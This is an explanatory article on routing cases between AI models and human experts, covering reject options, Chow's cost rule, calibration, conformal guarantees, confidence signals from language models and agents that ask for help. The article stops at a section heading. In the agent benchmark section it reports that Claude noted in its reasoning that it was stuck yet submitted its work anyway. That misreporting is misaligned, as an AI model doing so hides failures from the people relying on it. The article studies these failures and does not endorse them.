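# Routing cases between AI systems and human experts: when to defer, whom to assign, and how to audit the result

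## What a routing system does

A routing system divides decisions between an AI model and human experts. A case is any item that needs a decision, such as a scan, a card payment, a support question or a conference paper. The model decides some cases on its own, and the rest go to experts, who are qualified to decide them but can also get them wrong. The router is the rule or model that chooses which cases go to the experts. Hospitals, banks and social platforms build such systems mostly because they have far more cases than expert hours, and partly because people are better than the model at some cases and worse at others.

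The idea goes back to machines that read printed characters. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) gave separate weights to a wrong reading, a refusal to read and a correct reading, so refusing is the better choice when a guess is risky enough. Machine learning adopted this as the "reject option", and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the decades of work that followed. A plain reject option doesn't account for who handles the rejected case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017, formally published in 2018) included the expert's own errors in the router's training and named the approach learning to defer. In its hypothetical example, a model does badly on non-pigmented melanoma and the doctor working with it does even worse. A router that relies on the model's uncertainty sends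 those patients to the doctor, while one that compares the two error rates leaves them with the model.

### One case from arrival to outcome

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) uses purchases in an online shop as its running example. There are thousands of purchases a day, and fraud analysts have time to review only a small fraction of them, say 5%.

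The model turns the details of the purchase into a fraud score, and the score into a provisional answer, approve or decline. The router then determines whether that answer stands. It may be just a cut-off on the score, or a separate model. In some designs, the router filters out some cases before the model runs. This saves computation and works with any model. But Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a router without access to the model's output often cannot take the model's errors into account, and that designers typically use it only to catch cases unlike the training data.

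If the router keeps the purchase, it is a kept case and the model's answer goes out at once. Otherwise it is a passed case, and an expert decides it instead of the model, which is called deferral. A person or program must then choose the expert. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) route cases with three components: a classifier, a second model that estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on a given case, and an assigner that distributes cases within each analyst's capacity, the number of cases they can take in a given period. They tested the system on simulated analysts because large public datasets with several experts' decisions are lacking.

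Analysts are busy, so the purchase waits in a queue. The effect of such waits is clearest in content moderation. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer per month. In the paper's model, the AI's provisional answer determines whether a post stays up until a reviewer reaches it, and a harmful post left up does damage in every period in which people view it. So the AI's answer has consequences even for cases it does not finally decide. A router that sends too many cases to reviewers also lengthens the wait for every case behind them in the queue.

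An analyst decides whether to approve the purchase, perhaps with information that the model never had. The outcome record should hold the model's answer, the analyst's identity, her decision and the true outcome if it becomes known, which it often doesn't. When the analyst approves a fraudulent purchase, the fraud can surface later, but when she declines a purchase, nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. Leitão and colleagues discuss this as the problem of selective labels, where the data include the true outcome, or one party's answer, only for cases that were handled a certain way. The missing data affect both the evaluation of the current system and the development of the next version. In content moderation, for example, the reviewers' labels become the AI's training data, and the router determines which posts get a label.

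The last part is the audit, which checks whether the routing was right. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) explains what an auditor can measure when expert answers exist only for passed cases. If the operator also stored the model's answers on those cases, the auditor can compare both answers with the truth, case by case. The expert's accuracy minus the model's accuracy on the passed cases is the effect on passed cases, or how much passing them changed accuracy. If the operator withholds the model's answers or never generated them, the auditor can estimate the effect only for cases close to the router's cut-off. In both situations, the auditor still doesn't know what an expert would have answered on a kept case. To find out, she needs an audit sample, a set of cases that she draws by a known random rule and checks independently of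 the router.

### Three decisions

Most of the design questions involve three decisions: whether the AI should keep a case or pass it to an expert, which expert should get a given case, and which case a given expert should get. The last two are similar but can have different answers.

The simplest decision to write down is whether the model keeps a case or passes it to a human expert. In the notation of Palomba and colleagues, a system has a model f, a router g and an expert h. For a case x, the system's answer is f(x) if g(x) = 0 and h(x) if g(x) = 1. With a team of J experts, the router can instead return a number from 0 to J, where 0 stands for the model and j for expert j. As long as no expert runs out of time, the most accurate rule sends each case to the model or expert most likely to be right on it, which settles both whether to pass the case and to whom.

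Experts have limited time, but the rule considers each case separately. Leitão and colleagues point out that if one analyst is better than all the others at everything, the rule sends her every case passed to a human. She should instead get the hardest cases, where the others are most likely to err.

For example, suppose two cases are waiting and two analysts, Ana and Ben, have time for one each. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on the easy case and 90% on the hard one; Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. Ana is the better expert for either case. If she takes the easy one, the pair can expect 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 correct decisions. If she takes the hard one, they can expect 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. It is therefore better to give Ana the hard case, even though she is more likely to be wrong on it, and finding this assignment requires looking at both cases together. Lykouris and Weng treat this choice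 as a separate scheduling decision, which the system makes whenever a reviewer comes free. Alves and colleagues assign a whole set of cases together, with capacities that can change from day to day without retraining.

### Deferral, advice and review

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for several arrangements that give the expert quite different powers. Under deferral, either the model or the expert alone decides each case. Under advice, the expert decides every case, and the model provides a prediction, a score or an explanation. Advice may improve decisions, but it does not reduce the number of cases the expert must decide, however good the model is.

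A system that gives advice can still route the information. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that chooses, within a budget, the cases on which to show a person extra information such as a model's prediction. The value of showing it is the person's expected loss without the information minus their expected loss with it. The best policy shows the information where that value is positive and largest. The value can be negative, because extra information may confuse people or lead them to rely on a bad prediction. The calculation resembles the one for deferral, but it compares the same population of people with and without the information, rather than the expert with the model.

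Review is a different arrangement, in which the model answers first and a person accepts or replaces its answer. In *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues call this human oversight and distinguish it from systems in which an "orchestrator" (a router, in the terms used here) gives each case to one party or the other. Because the reviewer sees the model's answer, they may trust it too much or too little. Review also saves little time if someone has to check every answer. The usual remedy is to select which answers to check, which again requires a router.

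Real systems mix deferral and advice. Fraud analysts, for example, commonly see the model's score on the cases deferred to them. An auditor should then measure the analysts' accuracy with the score visible, because they see it when they decide real cases.

### A worked example: 1,000 cases

Suppose 1,000 cases arrive, 800 of them routine and 200 unusual. The model is right on 95% of the routine cases and 60% of the unusual ones. The expert is right on 90% of the routine cases and 85% of the unusual ones. The table gives the expected number of correct decisions under four ways of dividing the work.

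| Who decides | Routine (800) | Unusual (200) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| Expert decides everything | 720 | 170 | 890 |
| Perfect router: model takes routine, expert takes unusual | 760 | 170 | 930 |
| Imperfect router: passes 150 unusual and 50 routine | 757.5 | 157.5 | 915 |

The perfect router gets 40 more cases right than the expert alone, and the expert reviews only 200 cases instead of 1,000. A manager who compared only the expert's and the model's totals might give the expert every case, because the expert gets ten more right than the model.

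A good division of work beats the model or the expert alone because they err on different cases, a property called complementarity. It isn't enough for both to be accurate. If the expert were right on 96% of routine cases, she would beat the model on both kinds of case and get 768 + 170 = 938 right by herself. Splitting the work would then produce eight fewer correct decisions, and would be worthwhile only to save her time.

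Coverage is the share of all cases that the model keeps. The perfect and imperfect routers both have a coverage of 80%, because each passes 200 of the 1,000 cases to the expert, but the imperfect router passes some of the wrong ones. It leaves the model with 750 routine cases (712.5 right) and 50 unusual ones (30 right), and gives the expert 150 unusual cases (127.5 right) and 50 routine ones (45 right). The total is 915 correct decisions, 15 fewer than with the perfect router at the same coverage.

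Those 15 come from two kinds of routing error. The first is leaving an unusual case with the model when the router should have passed it to the expert. Each of these errors lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25, so 50 of them lower it by 12.5. The second is passing a routine case to the expert when the router should have left it with the model. Each of these lowers the expected number by 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, so 50 of them lower it by 2.5.

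The loss from a wrongly kept case is thus five times the loss from a wrongly passed one, so the router could pass every doubtful case if the expert had unlimited time. But if she can take exactly 200 cases, each routine case passed to her displaces an unusual one, and the combined loss is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.

If the router passes 200 cases to the expert, the total number of correct answers is 870 + 0.3u, where u is the number of unusual cases among those passed. A router that picks at random finds about 40 unusual cases and gets 882 right, hardly better than the model alone. A router that finds 67, a third of the unusual cases, gets about 890 right, slightly more than the expert alone, so even a mediocre router can be well worth having here.

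The effect on passed cases ties these figures together. On the imperfect router's 200 passed cases the expert gets 172.5 right, where the model would have got 137.5, so the effect is 35 cases in 200, or 17.5 percentage points. In general,

system accuracy = model's accuracy on all cases + (share of cases passed × effect on passed cases).

Here that is 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.175 = 0.915. For the perfect router, the effect is 25 points, so the result is 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.93.

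The perfect router leaves 70 wrong decisions, 40 by the model on routine cases and 30 by the expert on unusual ones. None of these is a routing error in the sense above, because each case went to the party more likely to get it right. An auditor who counts every bad outcome as bad routing will blame the router for mistakes that no sorting by kind could have avoided. A router that could pick whichever party was right on each case would get about 984 cases right, if the two err independently within each kind, and the remaining 16 are cases that both get wrong. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this limit with an artificial task in which the model is given one feature of a case and the expert is given another. When the answer depends on both features, even the ideal choice between model and expert falls short.

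The tally also counts all mistakes equally, which few organisations would do. Alves and colleagues note that in medicine, a false alarm is generally considered less harmful than a missed diagnosis. Weighting mistakes by their harm can change where a case should be sent.

The numbers in the example are invented, but the same pattern appears in real data. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied photographs of the retina that doctors and an algorithm had graded for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The doctors' error rate was roughly 5.5% and the algorithm's was 4%. Dividing the photographs between them lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%, even though the algorithm was better on average. The division helped because the algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs and far more than usual on a small set. Part of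 the improvement also came from extra grading, since the calculation used the time doctors saved on the automated photographs to have more doctors grade each of the remaining ones.

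## Passing a case on by fixed rule or by the model's uncertainty

The simplest routers use no information about the expert. Some pass on every case that meets any condition on a list, however confident the model is. Others estimate the chance that the model is wrong and pass the case on if that chance is too high. The two approaches catch different mistakes, so an organisation can sensibly use both.

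### Fixed rules

Under a fixed rule, a person must decide every case of a certain kind. These rules usually cover high stakes, such as a payment above a set amount; irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer's records; listed categories, such as messages that mention self-harm; and customers' requests for a person. None of these rules depends on the model's output, so a manager can write them before the model exists and an auditor can check them one at a time.

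The software company Port publishes a complete example. Port's *Routing decision* gives the default rules for whether an AI coding agent may take on a ticket, which is a request for a change to some piece of software. A ticket qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

- The service it affects is not in the most critical tier.
- Its "blast radius", or how much else the change could affect, is known and not high.
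- The service has no open incident.
- The ticket's priority is neither high nor critical.

A ticket that fails any one of these conditions goes to a human engineer. In Port's examples, a fix for a rare problem with expiring login tokens qualifies because it has medium priority and a low blast radius. A ticket that reads "Update auth service" fails because it has critical priority and an unknown blast radius. An AI model then writes a commentary on the decision for the engineer, but Port does not use the commentary as a second test.

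All four conditions concern how much damage a mistake could do, not how likely one is. They stop a confident agent from breaking a critical service, which a rule based on confidence would allow. But the rules, which Port calls "intentionally blunt", also let through a medium-priority ticket that the agent has misunderstood and send an engineer even the most trivial change to a critical service.

Fixed rules can also misroute cases when the records they depend on are incomplete or wrong. According to Port, tickets most often go to a human unexpectedly because the blast radius is unknown, meaning nobody has entered the service's dependencies. A missing service tier has the same effect, and a team that labels most of its work critical will block most delegation to the agent. These errors waste time but are otherwise safe. Recording a critical service as a minor one is more dangerous because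 the ticket goes straight to the agent and nothing looks wrong.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule combines the cost of a mistake with its probability. Chow returned to the reject option in a 1970 paper. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), that paper gave the best strategy when the probabilities are known and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections.

Let p be the chance that the model's answer on a case is wrong, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. Keeping the case costs pE on average. Passing it costs R. Passing is therefore cheaper when

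pE > R, or p > R/E.

If an error costs 100 and a review costs 8, the router should pass every case with more than an 8% chance of error. A case with a 5% chance of error costs 5 to keep and 8 to pass, while a case with a 20% chance costs 20 to keep and still only 8 to pass. (If the reviewer can also be wrong, p must exceed her own chance of error by 8 points, which the next section takes up.)

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the model was wrong on 5% of the 800 routine cases and 40% of the 200 unusual ones. At these prices, and with a reviewer who is always right, keeping every case costs 12,000 and passing every case on costs 8,000. Chow's rule keeps the routine cases, whose errors cost 4,000, and passes on the unusual ones, whose review costs 1,600, for a total of 5,600.

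For a yes-or-no question, the same rule passes on cases whose probability of yes falls within a middle band. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) defines the band using c, the cost of review relative to that of an error. The router answers yes if the probability is above 1 − c, answers no if it is below c, and passes on anything in between. With c = 0.08, it passes on cases between 8% and 92%. The paper also notes that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. Probabilities of 93% and 99% lead to the same decision, so a developer can train a router to find the two boundaries without estimating exact probabilities on either side of them.

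The band need not be symmetrical. Suppose that approving a fraudulent purchase costs 100, declining an honest one costs 20 and a review costs 8. If p is now the probability of fraud, approving costs 100p on average and declining costs 20(1 − p). Review is cheapest when both figures exceed 8, which happens when p is between 8% and 60%. Above 60% the router can decline without review, because a wrongly declined purchase costs much less than a missed fraud.

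Chow's rule also explains why some fixed rules make sense. If an error on a particular case would cost 10,000 and a review still costs 8, the threshold falls to 0.08%. No one could tell whether a model's chance of error was below that without checking many thousands of similar cases, so it is more honest to pass all such cases on for review than to claim to know.

### The risk-coverage curve and the choice of threshold

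Many organisations can't quantify the harm of an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes two alternatives that don't require this. The operator can limit the error among kept cases and keep as many cases as that limit allows, or set a minimum coverage (the share of cases kept) and make the error among them as low as possible. A hospital with a safety target would limit the error, while one with a fixed number of radiologist hours would set a minimum coverage. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) describes the same two options and proposes a method that learns a threshold for each class without requiring the operator to set an error limit or a minimum coverage.

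The risk-coverage curve shows the error rate at every possible confidence threshold. At each threshold, the model keeps the cases it is most confident about and passes on the rest. Coverage is the share of cases it keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The curve plots selective risk against coverage. If confidence is informative, the error rate falls as coverage falls.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare the actual curve with the best one possible for a model of the same overall accuracy. For the model that gets 880 of 1,000 cases right, a perfect ordering would put all 880 first, so the model could keep 88% of the cases without an error. At 95% coverage it would also keep 70 wrong answers, and its accuracy would be 880/950, or about 92.6%.

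Real orderings fall short of the perfect ordering for several reasons, only some of which come from the router. At 80% coverage, the perfect ordering gives 100% accuracy on kept cases. The router that sorted routine from unusual cases without a mistake had 95%, and the imperfect router had 92.8%. Rabanser and Papernot call the 2.2-point difference between those two routers ranking error, which arises because the imperfect router kept the wrong cases. The remaining 5 points are mistakes on routine cases, which a better ordering by kind of case would not remove. Some of these mistakes may be unpredictable from the data, and others may come from a model too simple for the task. Rabanser and Papernot add two more sources of the shortfall, the random error of a small validation set and a catch-all term that includes changes in the data.

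To set a threshold, a developer runs the model on validation cases it did not train on and picks a percentile of its confidence scores. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the 20th percentile, so a fifth of the validation cases fall below it and would go to experts. The share stays at about a fifth only as long as new cases resemble the validation cases. If new cases are harder, more of them fall below the threshold and the experts' queue grows.

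Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, used percentiles this way for a model that detects four findings on chest X-rays: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (effusion), fluid in the lungs (edema) and consolidation, where material fills the air spaces. They measured uncertainty by entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is highest when the model gives a finding a probability of 50%. They tried thresholds from about the 75th to the 95th percentile of entropy among correctly classified images. They chose the one with the best AUC on the images kept, among those that passed on no more than a set share of images, 25% by default. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random image with the finding above a random image without it.

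Across the twelve combinations of four findings and three public datasets, AUC on the images the router kept rose in eight and fell in four. For edema in the PadChest dataset, the router passed 15% of the images, and AUC on the rest rose from 75.6 to 78.8. For consolidation in the NIH dataset, it passed 43%, and AUC on the rest fell from 73.3 to 68.0. Aperstein and colleagues attribute the declines on the NIH images to differences between datasets. The share of images passed ranged from under 1% to 46% and exceeded the default cap in six of the twelve combinations.

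AUC is an awkward measure here because removing images also changes the mix that the model has to rank. The same project later used a more direct measure, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on images with a finding and on images without it. Ecosyste.ms' copy of *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026), a short description of the revised manuscript, reports that balanced accuracy rose by 0.04 to 0.09 for all four findings with 70% of the NIH images kept. This is better evidence that the threshold helps, though experts would have to read the other 30% of the images.

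### Calibration

Chow's rule compares the probability of error with a threshold set by the costs of errors and reviews, so the probability has to be accurate. Suppose a model reports a 5% chance of error on a group of cases where it is actually wrong 12% of the time. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 8, the router keeps those cases at an average cost of 12 each, when it could have passed them on for 8.

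To measure calibration, an analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 400 answers at 70% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points. The Brier score, often used alongside ECE, averages the squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so it also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

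The standard corrections use a validation set to adjust a model's reported confidence to match how often it is right. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant before they become probabilities, and a constant above 1 lowers an overconfident model's confidence in every case. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from reported confidence to the actual share of right answers.

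These repairs change the numbers but hardly change the order of the cases, which is why Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration without improving the ranking. If the router passes every case with more than an 8% estimated chance of error, recalibration can move many cases across that threshold, but if it passes the least confident 20%, it will pass nearly the same cases as before. To change which cases fall in that 20%, the developer needs a more informative score. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, combining several models and using richer features of the case both did better than rescaling.

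A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be useless for routing. A model that is right 88% of the time and reports 88% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to defer. Analysts therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that cannot separate right answers from wrong ones has an AUROC of 50%.

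### What conformal methods guarantee

A threshold that kept errors within 5% on validation cases may not do so on new ones. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often this happens. In simulations with 200 validation cases, they chose the threshold that left the most cases to the model while keeping the observed error within 5%. The error on new cases exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. This happens because choosing among many thresholds tends to favor one where the validation cases happened to be easy.

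Conformal methods and their relatives add a margin for this by replacing the observed error rate with an upper confidence bound. They then choose the largest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If no threshold qualifies, the router passes every case on. This guarantees, with a stated probability (such as 90%) over the random choice of calibration cases, that the error rate among kept cases is at most the chosen limit. The guarantee holds regardless of how the model works or whether its confidence is calibrated.

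Zhou and Wang allow a 10% risk that the guarantee fails and divide it among 200 candidate thresholds, which leaves 0.0005 for each. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of k kept cases in a row without an error would be 0.95 to the power k, which falls below 0.0005 once k reaches 149. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% therefore takes at least 149 kept cases, and a 10% limit takes 73. The cruder Hoeffding bound would require 1,520 and 380 cases, respectively, so 200 calibration cases would be too few to certify even a perfect model at either limit.

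The margin can greatly reduce coverage. In simulations where 10% of all cases were errors and the limit was also 10%, the exact binomial bound kept 54.5% of cases on average and never exceeded the limit in 100 trials. The threshold without a margin kept 98.2% and exceeded the limit in 9 trials. When 30% of cases were errors, the exact bound kept no cases at limits of 5% and 10%.

The guarantee limits the average error rate over all kept cases, whereas Chow's rule judges each case separately. With 1,000 kept cases, a 5% limit allows 900 to have a 1% chance of error and 100 to have a 41% chance. At the prices used above, the router should have passed those 100 on.

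Classic conformal prediction gives a different guarantee, which people sometimes confuse with this one. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one in, say, 90% of cases. A simple router keeps the cases where the set has a single answer and passes on the rest. But the 90% is an average over all cases, so the kept cases can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose half the cases get a single answer that is right 80% of the time, and the other half get two answers that always include the true one. The sets then contain the true answer in 90% of all cases, but 20% of the kept cases are wrong.

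All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. Zhou and Wang broke this assumption by calibrating on some groups of simulated cases and testing on others. Methods that had exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials under random splits now exceeded it in 9% to 30%. The cause was clear in a detector of AI-generated images, whose error rate depended on which generator had made the image. At one threshold, with a limit of 20%, the error rate among accepted images ranged from 0–2% for the easiest generators to 23–30% for the hardest. When they held out generators for testing, the detector never exceeded the limit if the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators, and always did if it included all three.

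One cautious fix is to compute a threshold for each group and use the strictest. This prevented most of the violations, but in the simulations with a 10% limit it reduced coverage from 62% to 2%.

Changes in how common each class is are easier to guard against. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) sets separate limits on false alarms and misses, each measured among the decided cases in its own class. If fraud becomes twice as common but fraudulent and honest purchases each look the same as before, both limits still hold. A single limit on overall error would not, because it depends on the proportion of fraud in the calibration data.

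### Where uncertainty misleads the router

Any rule based on uncertainty fails when the model is confident and wrong. Such a case ranks among the model's most certain, so lowering coverage doesn't send it to the expert until nearly every other case has gone. Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found that models predicting patients' conditions from several types of clinical data gave high uncertainty to correct predictions and low uncertainty to incorrect ones, particularly for conditions that were rare in the data. They warn that the usual aggregate measures can hide the problem. Because common conditions dominate the average, a router can score well overall and still keep the rare cases it should pass to the expert. An operator should therefore draw the risk-coverage curve for each condition as well as for all conditions together.

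Changed data makes confident errors more common. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change but the possible answers don't (as with a new scanner), from semantic shift, which typically brings in new classes (such as a new disease). *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested selective classifiers on distorted photographs and on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data. As the distortion grew, accuracy on kept cases fell further below the best possible curve. The model made more errors, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. Punzi and colleagues note that changes of this kind cause consistent errors, unlike an occasional odd case. An operator can look for such changes by monitoring the inputs and checking a sample of kept cases, but she can't rely on a rise in the share of cases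 passed, because the model keeps the cases it is confidently wrong about.

Passing a case may not help even when the model is right to be uncertain, as with the non-pigmented melanomas that the doctor judged even less accurately than the model did. Chest X-rays are a real example. *A Comparative Analysis of the Mamba, Transformer, and CNN Architectures* cites studies in which radiologists' agreement on findings such as pneumonia and consolidation had a kappa of only 0.2 to 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Consolidation is also one of the findings for which Aperstein and colleagues' router passed the most images. An ambiguous image is likely to be hard for both the model and the radiologist. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of error on such an image and the radiologist has a 35% chance. A review that costs 8 then prevents errors worth only 5 on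 average.

### Confidence signals from language models

A classifier that chooses among a few diagnoses gives each a probability. A language model writes free text and can word the same answer in many ways, so a developer has to construct a confidence score. There are three common ways to do it.

The cheapest way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it how confident it is as a number, which researchers call stated or verbalised confidence. Another is to read the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, the pieces of text it generates. One version, called P(True), shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes adding up the probabilities of the different spellings of "True" and of "False" as the next token, then using the share for "True" as the score. The model doesn't have to write anything for this step.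 The last method, agreement or self-consistency, has the model answer the same question several times and uses the share of answers that match the most common one as the score. Agreement works without access to token probabilities, but ten answers cost roughly ten times as much as one.

In small models, stated confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, gave a value near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Because the score almost never varies, a threshold on it can do little to sort cases. The spread of the model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

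For larger models, the comparisons give conflicting results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) summarises earlier work in which one team found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, another found token probabilities better on less common questions, and a third found agreement better than stated confidence. Its own experiments suggest these results may conflict because the best measure can change with how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers are identical.

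A small direct comparison shows the same thing. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the signals for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. All three signals correlated weakly with correctness. Agreement had the highest rank correlation, at 0.31, followed by stated confidence at 0.21 and P(True) at 0.19. But stated confidence gave a better risk-coverage curve than agreement, with an error rate on kept questions, averaged over all levels of coverage, of 30% rather than 44%. With only 50 questions, the confidence intervals were too wide to show which signal was better.

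The signals were even worse on 50 AIME competition mathematics problems, where the model got almost nothing right. The program could read a stated confidence on only three of the problems, and those values averaged 92%. A router most needs to pass cases on when the model is this inaccurate, but a 90% threshold would have kept some of the three. The paper concludes that no signal was reliable enough to use alone.

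Training can improve the scores. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a fine-tuning method, CalibSFT, on models that reason at length before they answer. The table gives its results for two of the signals, with all figures multiplied by 100.

| Signal and measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability: AUROC, familiar types of question | 83.6 | 87.7 |
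| Token probability: Brier score, unfamiliar types | 31.2 | 22.8 |
| Agreement: ECE, familiar types | 17.6 | 9.7 |
| Agreement: ECE, unfamiliar types | 30.5 | 18.2 |

In this test, the agreement score also used the model's stated confidence, averaged over the matching answers. The improvement is large, and an AUROC of 88 is good enough to rank cases usefully. But on unfamiliar questions, the confidence was still off by 18 points on average after training, which makes a rule such as "pass above an 8% chance of error" close to meaningless. For now, an operator would do better to use these scores only to rank cases, and to set the threshold by checking real answers from her own cases.

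### When agents ask for help

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. It often doesn't produce a single answer that can be given a confidence score. In many products, the agent decides when to stop and ask a person, so its request for help is the routing decision. The agent can err by failing to ask a necessary question or by asking an unnecessary one.

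Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured both errors. Annotators removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. One task was to find "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could not guess the missing facts or find them by searching, but it could ask another language model, which played the person and gave a fact only if the question was aimed at it. Most gaps became visible only after the agent had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the SQL tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could read the task and not explore the database.

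In the table, missed requests are gaps the agent never resolved by asking, and needless questions are questions that matched no gap. The last two columns give the share of tasks the agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model and task | Missed requests | Needless questions | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86% | 45% | 86% | 5% |
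| GPT-5.4, SQL | 77% | 46% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 41% | 64% | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 39% | 46% | 91% | 39% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 77% | 44% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 73% | 48% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 64% | 53% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 65% | 74% | 69% | 9% |

Every model missed more than a third of the requests it should have made, and more than 60% on software tasks. The models also asked many useless questions, so making them ask more often would not be enough.

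The low solve rates partly reflect the test's design. An agent must resolve every gap to solve a task, and one with a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only about 14% of the time. In ordinary work, some gaps matter little and some guesses turn out right, so the rates of missed and needless questions are a better guide to the agents' judgement.

The models also differed in how they failed. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without detecting that anything was missing, whereas Claude often did detect a problem. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. A router that checked the agent's reasoning could have caught these cases, but not those in which the agent expressed no doubt.

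Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. After training, the model failed less often to ask when it needed to, asked fewer needless questions, and solved more tasks. Training on either SQL or software tasks also helped on the other, which suggests the model learned something general about noticing gaps. Each evaluation used only 30 tasks.

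Newer models still rarely ask users for clarification. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involve finding information, where most of these omissions occur, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of runs. Of the 609 questions from all the models, only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% were about no requirement at all.

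An explicit instruction, which resembles a fixed rule, worked far better than the agents' own sense of what they were missing. When the user had said she wanted to review first, the agents asked in 78% of runs on tasks that involve taking an action, compared with 16% when she had told them to go ahead. They still failed to ask in about a fifth of the runs where she wanted a review, so an operator who needs a review every time should have the software block the action until a person approves it.

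Asking did not reliably improve the results either. Among runs of the same task, those with a question scored higher than those without for four models and lower for five. Part of the reason is that the simulated user contradicted the task in 9% of its replies, and runs with a contradictory reply scored 0.14 on average, against 0.29 for the others. Real users may be more or less consistent, but they can also answer a good question incorrectly.

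Both benchmarks treat the person as always available. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) instead models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it again or ask. A successful search spares the person an interruption and leaves her free for the other agents. Once an agent has finished all the work it can do without the information, the best policy uses two thresholds on the number of failed searches to determine whether it should search again or ask. In the terms of Chow's rule, the cost of a review now depends on which other agents are waiting, rather than being fixed at 8. Giving an agent more work that it can do without the answer can lead it to ask sooner, presumably because it loses less by waiting, and this increases the demand on the person.

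## Comparing the model with the expert, case by case

In learning to defer, the router uses information about the expert as well as the model. The developer trains it on past cases for which the organisation has both the expert's answer and the true one, so that it can estimate whether the model or the expert is more likely to be right on each new case.

### The system's loss and the best rule

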